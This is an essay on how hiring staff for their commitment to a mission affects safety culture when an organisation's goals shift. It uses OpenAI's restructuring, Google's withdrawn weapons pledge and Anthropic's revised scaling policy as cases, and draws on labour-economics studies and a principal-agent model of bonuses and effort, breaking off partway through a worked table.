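# How mission-motivated hiring affects safety culture when an organisation's goals shift

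## Missions, safety culture and the AI companies whose goals have shifted

Hospitals, charities and regulators have long recruited people who care about the organisation's purpose, and in the past decade several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have done the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest current example. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former employees of OpenAI, a rival developer, founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their early hires came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy experts who work on preventing harm from advanced AI. By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees and was listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

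An AI company that hires people for their commitment to its mission relies on them for part of its safety. An employee may run a test that no rule requires, or tell a manager that a product is not ready, because they took the job out of concern about the danger. If the company's goals then shift, its written procedures and committees may all remain in place. The effect on the safeguards these employees provided is harder to know, and depends on how they respond.

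### Four terms

A *mission* is the purpose, other than profit, that an organisation says it serves. A free clinic's mission, for example, is to treat people who cannot pay. *Mission-motivated staff* are people who gain something they value, beyond pay, when the organisation advances that purpose, such as a nurse who could earn more at a private practice but stays at the clinic for the sake of its patients. *Mission match* is how closely the nurse's own aims agree with what the clinic pursues. It can fall without any change in the nurse, for instance if the clinic begins to favour patients with insurance.

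*Safety culture* means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation look for hazards, report them and are listened to. The clinic has a good safety culture if a nurse reports that two drugs in similar bottles were nearly mixed up and the manager moves one of them the same day. An *internal check* is anything inside an organisation that can stop, delay or expose an unsafe decision by its managers, such as a pharmacist who can refuse when the clinic's director wants to use up expired stock.

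AI companies have formal checks of this sort. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, a designated officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model. The policy also lets staff report breaches anonymously, bars retaliation against those who do, and has the board receive quarterly updates on such reports. Even these provisions depend on motivation, because a reporting channel works only if somebody notices a breach and cares enough to report it. Other checks are unwritten, such as a manager's worry that a whole team will resign.

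### How goals shift

A shift in goals is simplest when managers announce it, either by publishing a new aim or by withdrawing an old promise. Staff can then compare the old goals with the new ones and decide whether they still want the job.

When a company's goals shift slowly, employees may find no single step large enough to resign over, even when each step has a date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships. "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, remarked in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

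Managers can also keep a mission statement's wording but change what they take it to permit. A mission to "benefit humanity" can justify giving research away or selling a product to fund more research. This is awkward for staff who object, because managers can accurately reply that the mission statement is the same one those staff signed up to.

Finally, a company's goals may stay the same while competition makes them harder to pursue. A promise to stop work if a product proves dangerous is harder to keep when a company has close rivals, so its safeguards can change as much as they would if its mission had shifted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) that the company's people understand the stakes, "but they are locked in a race to get there first."

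Real cases seldom fit one description, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about which description is right.

### OpenAI: nonprofit, capped profit, public benefit corporation

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company whose work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The announcement was also a recruiting pitch, in which OpenAI hoped that its goal and structure were "what matters most to the best in the field." In the copy that Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely" and reads "as possible."

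The first structural change came on 11 March 2019, when OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came ahead of their financial stake. OpenAI also described "startup-like equity" as a way to attract employees, so from then on a recruit could join for the shares as well as the mission.

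OpenAI's tax returns give a finer record. American nonprofits describe their mission in them each year, and the Internal Revenue Service can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, lined up the returns for 2016 to 2024:

| Return for | Change in the stated mission |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | Drops the wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
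| 2021 | Replaces helping the world build safe AI with developing it in-house |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

The last cut to OpenAI's mission statement removed both the reference to safety and the phrase about financial return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in the texts reprinted in that article the word first appears in 2022. The earlier versions all contained the phrase "safe AI technology." OpenAI had already used the short 2024 sentence to open a March 2019 post, where it added a second half about attempting "to build safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our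 mission*, OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal."

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit dedicated to that same mission." But the new structure removed the limits on profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

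Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, sees these changes as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he also equates the 26% stake with giving up nearly three-quarters of the nonprofit's control. That overstates the loss, since the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also imposed conditions, including that OpenAI write the charitable mission into the corporation's founding certificate, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. Ebrahim adds that the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and that a safety committee of the foundation has powers that could include halting a release. His stronger objection is that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the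 company's board, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

On paper, OpenAI has kept the central sentence of its mission but dropped the limits that once accompanied it. This is closer to reinterpreting its purpose than to announcing a new one, and it leaves an employee who joined in 2016 and one who joined in 2026 with quite different ideas of what that sentence commits the company to.

### Google: a withdrawn pledge

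In 2018 Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI tools for weapons or surveillance. It removed that pledge from its AI principles on 4 February 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The new text refers to "appropriate human oversight" and to alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, explained the change by citing "global competition" for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

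A year later, Google described the revision in its *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) as reflecting its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", which is a mild way to describe removing a flat prohibition. Still, the prohibition was a limit on Google's conduct. The company had never presented abstaining from weapons work as its reason for existing, and most of its employees had presumably not joined for that.

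### Anthropic: the pause commitment and the stock market

Anthropic's limit on its own conduct was much more closely tied to the company's reason for existing. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

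Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the more ambitious industry-wide measures "unilaterally." An appendix keeps a narrower promise to delay. It applies when Anthropic has a significant lead in developing highly capable models and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met.

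Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post that accompanied the new version. Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds had done little to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that later models would need, including security against the most capable state hackers. The policy itself adds that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays a blunter remark from an executive, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen," so Anthropic was relaxing the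 commitment in anticipation of a race that would make keeping it harmful.

According to the post, Anthropic meant the old policy to work as "an internal forcing function" that compelled the company to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and made their importance clear to a large and growing staff. The company says this worked. In the new version, it tries to keep the effect by publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. It also adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. The new policy promises regular-clearance employees the unredacted reports, which gives staff more information, but they no longer have a fixed rule to cite to a manager who wants to go ahead.

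Nine months later, on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company closed the sale the next day at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for investors, gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other stockholder matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply vote in a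 new purpose, but they can make the existing one more expensive to pursue by selling their shares when it costs them money.

### Whether Anthropic's goals have changed

Anthropic denies that its goals have shifted. "We remain true to our vision," a spokesperson told Nolan, describing AI systems that put safety and humans at the centre and benefit humanity as much as possible. On this account, the company planned from the start to stay at the front of the field and show that a careful developer could succeed commercially, which would push its competitors to be careful too.

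Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." Many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to cause a fatal catastrophe. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, which the company warns against, and of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," it concludes. The first signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than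 1,000 signers within a week.

The statement accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." Anthropic did weaken its pledge in the February 2026 rewrite, but it did so openly, publishing the new text along with its reasons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

The two sides disagree partly about what the goal was, so the weaker pledge does not settle whether it changed. If the mission is for the world to come safely through the arrival of powerful AI, the pause commitment was a means to that end, and dropping it once it no longer works is consistent with the mission. If the mission was to be the company that would stop, it has changed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sees a gradual shift from one to the other. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*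 (Constantin, 2026), he warns of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." Coxon is no less alarmed, but considers Anthropic's efforts genuine and blames the AI race.

The legal purpose is too broad to decide between them. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, suggested the more practical test of what the company does "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." The February rewrite is some evidence for the critics, although Anthropic would reply that it was concerned about harm to the world's safety as well as to its own business.

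Anthropic's decision can change an employee's mission match before the argument about it is settled, and the effect depends on why that person joined. A researcher who joined in 2023 because the company promised to stop if it could not make a model safe has lost part of what made the job worth taking, whatever the founders intend. A colleague who joined because they believed a careful company should be at the front of AI development has lost little or nothing.

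An employee in the first position may leave, which removes any check that person provided but can also alert outsiders. Another may stay but do less, and may well first neglect the careful work that no manager measures. A third may stay and object. The standard terms for leaving and objecting, *exit* and *voice*, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. The workforce can also change without anyone resigning, slackening or complaining, because a company that grows past 5,000 people must keep hiring, and recruits who arrive after the shift may be coming for the new aims or for the pay.

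## How a mission attracts certain applicants and lowers the pay they accept

The pay an applicant will accept gives an employer some clue to why they want the job. Economists explain this with *compensating differentials*, the idea that when two jobs need the same skills, the more agreeable one can pay less and still find staff. The idea goes back to Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. A mission makes a job more agreeable only to people who care about it, so only those applicants will accept lower pay because of it.

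### The reservation wage

Take a person whose best alternative job, their *outside option*, pays w₀ a year and has no mission that matters to them. Let m be the amount of yearly pay they would give up to work on the mission. A job at the mission-driven organisation that pays w is then worth w + m to them, and they accept it if w + m is at least w₀. The lowest pay they will take, their *reservation wage*, is therefore

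w₀ − m

Each extra dollar of m, the value a person places on working for the mission, lowers their reservation wage by a dollar. For somebody who does not care about the mission, m is zero and the reservation wage is what they could earn elsewhere.

Suppose three equally skilled engineers could each earn $200,000 at an ordinary company. Anna values the mission at $60,000 a year, Ben at $25,000 and Carl at nothing. Their reservation wages (the lowest pay they would accept to work on the mission) are $140,000, $175,000 and $200,000.

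| Wage offered | Who accepts | Average m of those who accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $130,000 | Nobody | – |
| $150,000 | Anna | $60,000 |
| $180,000 | Anna and Ben | $42,500 |
| $200,000 | Anna, Ben and Carl | about $28,300 |

If an employer offers $150,000, only Anna accepts, and the employer does not need to ask anyone about their motives. Low pay therefore works as a *screening* device that separates motivated applicants from the rest. If the employer offers $200,000, all three engineers accept, and it cannot tell which of them are motivated by the mission.

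Anna's *wage discount* is the gap between what she could earn elsewhere and what she accepts. At a salary of $150,000, her discount is $50,000, which is less than m, the $60,000 value she places on the mission. The discount therefore gives only a minimum for m. At $200,000 she takes no discount, although she cares about the mission just as much.

Delfgaauw and Dur (2007), in *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation*, explain why an employer usually should not offer the lowest wage that anyone will accept, even if low pay selects for commitment. In their model, workers know how motivated they are and the employer does not. A higher wage makes it more likely that someone takes the job, but it also attracts less motivated applicants. At $140,000, only Anna would accept, and she may never see the advertisement. The best wage balances the chance of filling the post against the likely recruit's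 motivation and the extra money paid to people who would have accepted less. An earlier model by Handy and Katz favoured a very low wage, but Delfgaauw and Dur point out that it assumes an endless supply of applicants of every type.

The discount also depends on what other employers offer. Suppose a rival with the same mission opens next door and pays $180,000. Anna's best alternative is now worth $240,000 to her, the rival's salary plus the $60,000 she places on the mission, so her reservation wage at the first organisation rises from $140,000 to $180,000. She is as committed as before, but she can now serve the cause without accepting a lower salary than the rival pays. Delfgaauw and Dur exclude this case by assuming that no nearby employer offers work with the same appeal. The assumption fits a town's only hospice better than it fits AI companies, several of which tell applicants that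 they are making powerful AI safe. How far it fails for these companies depends on whether applicants believe them all equally.

### Evidence that people accept less

*Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) summarises some early examples that the economist Robert Frank collected in 1996. Undergraduates at Cornell University said they would take a 50% pay cut to write advertisements for the American Cancer Society instead of Camel cigarettes. Public-interest lawyers accepted much lower pay than associates at private firms. In lawsuits over smoking, expert witnesses who favoured regulation volunteered, while the cigarette lobby had to pay its witnesses heavily.

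The students' answers were hypothetical, and their choice combined two motives. Some of the 50% may reflect a wish to fight cancer and some a distaste for selling cigarettes, so the figure overstates what they would give up to leave an ordinary job for a charity. Frank nevertheless argues in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy* that firms whose staff can credibly feel they are doing some good have a very powerful advantage in recruiting, and that this advantage is probably the main way such firms make up for their higher costs.

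Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments with real money in online labour markets. The workers did not know they were taking part in research.

The first experiment took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for a few cents each. Posing as a company, Burbano recruited workers for a short survey and then offered them a one-minute job interpreting an image. Most of them first read a message about the company's gifts to charity, but a control group did not. Each worker marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. Burbano then drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had marked that amount as acceptable. Workers had no reason to overstate the pay they needed, because asking for more could not raise the payment and could lose them a job they wanted.

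Among 434 workers, the average reservation wage was 15.8 cents without the message and 14.0 cents with it, a difference that met only the loosest usual standard for statistical significance. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than others, and the message reduced that premium by about 6 cents.

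For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a market for larger freelance jobs. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the control group's $131. Later papers tend to repeat the 44% figure, but it comes from only 79 bidders and depends heavily on a few very high bids. Removing the extreme bids and adjusting for some differences between bidders reduced the gap to around $30. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, so its social content may not explain the whole gap.

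It is also unclear why these workers accepted less pay. Burbano surveyed the Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the charity message. Those who thought it showed that the company would treat its workers well had asked for nearly 4 cents less than the others. Seeing the job as a way to give to charity made no clear difference after controlling for their other answers. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the workers' reasons had little to do with a mission, since a purely selfish worker also prefers an honest employer. A recruit who accepts less pay because they hope for a trustworthy boss may be no more likely than others to report a hazard that threatens strangers.

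For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a working data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They sent each of the 1,103 people who replied one of four emails, chosen at random. The emails offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and half of them included four sentences saying that the firm served charitable clients at cost, for example on projects to improve poor children's access to education. They then compared the share of people in each group who applied.

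| | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No social message | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Social message | 38.2% | 49.4% |

Four sentences about charity had about three-quarters of the effect of an extra $4 an hour. If the response to pay is roughly linear over this range, the message helped the firm recruit about as much as an extra $3 an hour would have.

Hedblom and colleagues then hired 170 of the applicants to record details from street photographs. On alternate days, all the workers saw a note saying that the day's client was a nonprofit, whichever email had recruited them. The researchers could therefore separate the kind of person a cause attracts from the effect that a reminder of the cause has on anyone's work, which most studies of pay and motivation do not do. They estimated that the people recruited with the social message took about 15% less time over each photograph and were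 about 4% more accurate. These recruits also valued their free time more highly.

Higher pay also attracted better workers. It raised accuracy by about 13%, and combining it with the social message attracted faster workers than either did alone. These results are compatible with the example of the three engineers, in which higher pay attracts less motivated applicants. That example assumed equal skill, while these applicants differed in skill. The researchers also measured speed and accuracy, not how much the workers cared about children's education, and skilled workers need not care more. Hedblom and colleagues mention an experiment by List and Momeni in which social-responsibility messages led some workers to misbehave on the job.

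The pay people give up on a one-minute task or ten days of data entry may be a poor guide to what they will give up over a career. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) used Swedish records covering the whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors seemed, and counted the top fifth as sustainable. They then compared similar men in the same detailed occupation, such as an accountant at a water company and an accountant at a plastics manufacturer.

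The men in sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than men in other sectors. The gap was about 13% in occupations that exist in almost every sector, and about 5% among people who had worked in both kinds of sector. Even within a single industry, staff at the firm with the best environmental rating earned about 4% less than their peers at other firms.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether workers accept lower pay from sustainable employers because the jobs are better in other ways. Workers in sustainable sectors did not have shorter hours, and their pay had not caught up even after more than ten years in the job. The researchers also accounted for how secure and how physically demanding people thought the work in each sector was. They concede that no single test is conclusive. A sustainable sector is a much weaker attraction than a mission, because plenty of people at a water company presumably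 took the job for reasons other than sustainability. If even this weaker attraction produces a pay gap of several per cent, a purpose that people organise their careers around could well produce a larger one.

*The price of morals*, a study of American business economists, gives a much larger estimate. Those in the for-profit sector earned almost 150% more than their nonprofit counterparts, after a statistical correction for the kinds of people who choose each sector. That would mean the nonprofit economists gave up about 60% of what they could have earned, though the reliability of this estimate depends on how well the correction works.

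### Lower pay or lower ability

Suppose that a mission-driven organisation pays an engineer $150,000 when engineers on average earn $200,000. If she could get $200,000 elsewhere, she is giving up $50,000 a year. If nobody else would pay her more than $150,000, she is giving up nothing, and her employer has hired a weaker engineer at the going rate. The visible pay gap is the sum of two parts:

average pay − her pay = (average pay − what she could earn elsewhere) + (what she could earn elsewhere − her pay)

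The first part reflects her ability and the second is her wage discount. Pay records show only the total.

A team that accepts low pay out of commitment will look hard for safety faults, but one that accepts it because its members have no better offers may look just as hard and lack the ability to find them. This problem does not arise in Delfgaauw and Dur's model, because workers there differ only in motivation. Handy and Katz's model does allow for it. As Barigozzi and Burani (2015) recount in *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers*, low pay in that model attracts managers who are more committed to a nonprofit's cause but also less able, and who could not earn more elsewhere.

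Barigozzi and Burani reach a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms compete for the same workers. Only one firm has a mission, and neither can observe an applicant's ability or motivation. Unless one firm is strong enough to hire everyone, the motivated workers at every level of ability join the firm with the mission and the rest join the other, so the mission does not in itself attract less able people. The mission firm's staff are, on average, more able than the other firm's if able people tend to care more about the mission, less able if they tend to care less, and equally able if ability and motivation are unrelated.

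In a wide range of cases in this model, motivated workers earn less at the mission-driven firm than the other firm would have paid them. The gap grows with ability because the mission-driven firm raises pay less steeply for extra skill. But the gap comes mainly from the other firm's better technology. When the two firms are equally productive, motivated workers put in more effort at the mission-driven firm and earn more there than they would at the other.

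*The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation* sets out three ways a higher salary can change who applies. It can attract applicants who are more skilled but less motivated, as most people would expect. If skill and motivation tend to go together, it can also attract applicants who are better on both counts, or worse on both. An employer that does not know how the two are related among its likely applicants cannot be sure how a pay rise will affect its workforce.

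To separate ability from motivation, researchers need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on pay. The Swedish study has one because the men in it took reasoning tests and were interviewed by a psychologist when they enlisted for military service. Those in sustainable sectors scored higher on both. They averaged 5.7 on the nine-point reasoning scale, against 5.0 for other workers, and 38% had a university degree, against 12%. Lower ability is therefore unlikely to explain their lower pay. Frank's comparison of expert witnesses supports the same conclusion, since the volunteers were better qualified than those the cigarette lobby paid.

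Researchers can also follow the same person between jobs, which removes the effect of any lasting differences in ability, including those a test would miss. Krueger and colleagues did this for workers who moved between sustainable and other sectors and found a pay gap of about 5%. An ordinary comparison of the same group gave almost the same figure, so hidden differences in ability do not seem to have distorted that comparison much. Cassar and Meier describe management consultants who accepted lower pay while working on projects for nonprofits, although the tasks were the same as on commercial projects.

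Experiments like Burbano's avoid the problem differently, by randomising who sees the message. The two groups should then be about equally able, so skill should not explain a difference in the pay they ask for. But these experiments provide little information about an organisation's existing staff. For them, the most direct evidence would be the best rival offer each person had when they accepted the job, because it shows what another employer thought their skills were worth.

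### Whether AI safety staff take a discount

Rival offers are also the only sensible comparison for people who work on safety at the leading AI companies. These companies pay so well that a safety researcher could turn down a much larger offer from a competitor and still earn many times the average salary, and at least as much as most engineers.

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described a small group of researchers who can command extraordinary pay and keep moving between companies. Some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. According to one source, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission.

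The example of the three engineers shows why he might worry. Once a company pays what its rivals pay, Carl applies along with Anna, and the wage no longer separates them. The company then has to rely on interviews and similar tests, which are weaker because, as Delfgaauw and Dur note, applicants can choose how they present themselves. Carl would find it far easier to express concern about AI risk for an hour than to give up $50,000 a year.

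The nearest thing to a public test came in 2025, when Meta made very large offers to researchers at rival companies and some of them declined. It is tempting to treat the difference between the offer and the researcher's existing pay as the price they put on the mission. But a refusal shows only that

current pay + expected gain on shares + value of the mission + everything else ≥ the offer

A researcher who earns $5 million a year and turns down $20 million a year from Meta would appear to give up $15 million a year. But if they expect their shares to gain $12 million a year, the sacrifice is only $3 million. The mission may explain some of that, but so may colleagues they like or a poor opinion of Meta. According to Axios, top researchers also want plenty of computing power, a say in what their company builds and room to follow their own technical ideas. A researcher with no interest in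 safety could refuse the offer for any of these other reasons.

Refusals are also more newsworthy than acceptances, so a handful of them doesn't show how common they were. They also aren't specific to safety staff, because Meta was recruiting for a group whose aim is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the researchers it wanted need not have worked on safety. Several of those who accepted left soon afterwards, some for OpenAI, which suggests that money alone was not enough to keep them either.

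A comparison of pay between safety researchers and *capabilities* researchers, who work on making models more powerful, would have to include job offers from other companies. If a company paid both groups on the same scale, their salaries would show no gap, even if every safety researcher had turned down a better-paid capabilities job elsewhere.

A comparison between AI companies and the nonprofits or government institutes that work on AI safety would probably show a large pay gap, but differences in ability could explain part of it, since some of the people at those institutes may never have had an offer from a company. Different beliefs about how to reduce the danger could also explain part of it. Two equally committed researchers may agree that a company is dangerous, but one may take a government salary to stay out of it while the other earns far more by joining it in the hope of making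 it less dangerous.

None of this evidence measures the wage discount among AI safety staff well. The experiments and the Swedish records concern other kinds of work, and accounts of AI researchers' careers leave out most of what a calculation would require. Some safety staff have probably given up money, particularly those who joined young companies whose shares might have become worthless, but any estimate of how many did so, or how much they gave up, would be a guess. Theory doesn't help much either, because in Barigozzi and Burani's model a company with a mission pays its motivated staff less only if its technology is behind its rival's, and Anthropic's is not.

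### What a discount reveals

Even a well-measured pay discount reflects only how much a recruit valued the mission, as they understood it, when they accepted the job. If they turned down $200,000 a year elsewhere to work for $150,000, and nothing else about the job explains the choice, they valued the mission at $50,000 a year or more at that time.

Suppose that two researchers joined Anthropic in 2023 on those terms, one for its promise to pause and the other for the idea of a careful company at the front of the field, and that each valued the mission at $60,000. Both accepted the same discount, so the company can't tell them apart from its payroll. If the first researcher has valued the mission at only $20,000 since Anthropic narrowed the promise in February 2026, their reservation wage has risen from $140,000 to $180,000, while the second researcher's is unchanged. The company still pays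 each of them $150,000, and its managers may not learn of the change until the first researcher resigns, asks for more money or starts to work differently.

Accepting a lower salary also doesn't show that a person has the courage to tell a manager to delay a launch. People make the salary decision once and in private, usually before they know their colleagues. Asking for a delay is public, and it may put them at odds with people they have come to like.

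The discount may shrink when an employer's reputation suffers. Krueger and colleagues used an index of critical news coverage to track Swedish firms and found that wages were higher in years when the index rose. The theory predicts this if staff think less of their employer and want more money to work there. But the index covers bad management and poor treatment of workers as well as environmental damage, so, as with Burbano's survey, some employees may have cared less about the harm their firm did to others than about how it was likely to treat them.

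## How a shared mission substitutes for bonuses, and what the theory predicts when it changes

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, two economists at the London School of Economics, combines pay, effort and mission in one small model. The model predicts how hard a recruit will work and what their employer loses if the mission changes, neither of which a wage discount shows. Besley and Ghatak had schools, hospitals, charities and government departments in mind, but the algebra is not specific to them.

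### Effort, bonus and mission

An employer hires one employee for one project, which either succeeds or fails. The employee chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and e is also the chance of success, so an effort of 0.6 gives a 60% chance. Effort lowers the employee's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort lowers it by more than the last. The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the employee tried, so it can reward only success.

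If the project succeeds, the employer gains π, which may be money, satisfaction or both. The employee gains θ, the value they place on having advanced the mission, and a bonus b. They also receive base pay w whatever happens, and w cannot fall below a floor, because the employee has no savings to live on if the project fails. The employee's expected payoff is

e(b + θ) + w − e²/2

A little more effort raises the expected reward at a rate of b + θ and raises the cost at a rate of e. The employee keeps adding effort until the two are equal, so

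e = b + θ

A mission that an employee values at $1,000 has the same effect on their effort as a $1,000 bonus. The employer can therefore substitute the mission for the bonus and save the money.

Base pay has no effect on effort, so the employer sets it at the floor. The employer's own expected payoff is what it keeps from a success, multiplied by the chance of one, minus base pay:

(π − b)(b + θ) − w

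A slightly larger bonus makes success more likely, and each extra success is worth π − b. But the employer also pays the larger bonus for successes that would have come anyway, and the chance of those is b + θ. The best bonus balances the gain against the cost, at π − b = b + θ, which gives

b = (π − θ)/2 and e = (π + θ)/2

This holds under two conditions. First, the employee must value success less than the employer does (θ below π). An employee who values it more gets no bonus and works at e = θ. Second, the employee's payoff must be at least u, the value of their outside option. If it is lower, the employer has to raise the bonus to √(2(u − w)) − θ, which makes the employee just willing to stay.

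Effort under this contract is lower than both sides would like. If the employer could observe effort and pay for it directly, they would agree on e = π + θ, capped at 1, which is up to twice the effort the bonus produces. To get that much effort through a bonus, the employer would have to give the employee all of π. An employee with savings could pay for that contract in advance, but the model assumes employees have none.

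### Why well-matched organisations pay smaller bonuses

Suppose a successful treatment programme is worth π = 0.8 to the free clinic. A nurse who shares the clinic's aims values success at θ = 0.4. An equally skilled nurse at a second clinic, who has different ideas about whom to treat, values it at 0.1.

The first clinic is well matched with its nurse. Its best bonus is 0.2, and the nurse's effort is 0.6. The second clinic has to offer a bonus of 0.35 and gets an effort of 0.45. The first nurse's θ is 0.3 higher, and half of that difference goes into extra effort and half into a smaller bonus.

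Across organisations, then, large bonuses go with low effort, even though a larger bonus would make either nurse work harder. Someone who compared only pay and results might wrongly conclude that bonuses reduce effort. In *Solving Agency Problems*, a later and less technical account, Besley and Ghatak (2014) suggested treating incentive pay as a symptom, since employers rely on it most where staff care least.

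Besley and Ghatak cite studies of American hospitals to support their model in their 2005 paper. For-profit hospitals tie more of their managers' pay to performance than nonprofit hospitals do. Compensating differentials do not explain this, because they account for how much people earn, not how much of it depends on results. The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit an older explanation, in which nonprofit managers have more duties that are hard to measure. Besley and Ghatak present their explanation of weak incentives in public service as an addition to the older one.

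Competition for staff tends to produce good matches. If a clinic and a nurse share aims but each works with someone else, they could create more value together, so each could offer the other better terms than their current partners can. Besley and Ghatak prove that the only stable arrangement is one in which every employer with a mission has staff who share it. The proof assumes that everyone can see what everyone else cares about and that staff can change jobs freely, and they describe the result as an idealised benchmark. Real employers have to search, so Besley and Ghatak's 2018 review, *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, stresses selecting the right people where motivation varies.

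### What happens when the mission changes

Suppose the clinic starts to favour insured patients. The nurse has nothing against these patients but did not take the job for them, so her θ falls from 0.4 to 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, base pay is zero and success is still worth 0.8 to the clinic. The last row of the table shows a nurse who thinks the new goal is harmful, a case the 2005 model does not cover.

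| Situation | θ | Bonus | Effort | Clinic's payoff | Nurse's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared mission | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Nurse indifferent, old bonus | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Nurse indifferent, best new bonus | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Nurse indifferent, outside option of 0.10 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.158 | 0.10 |
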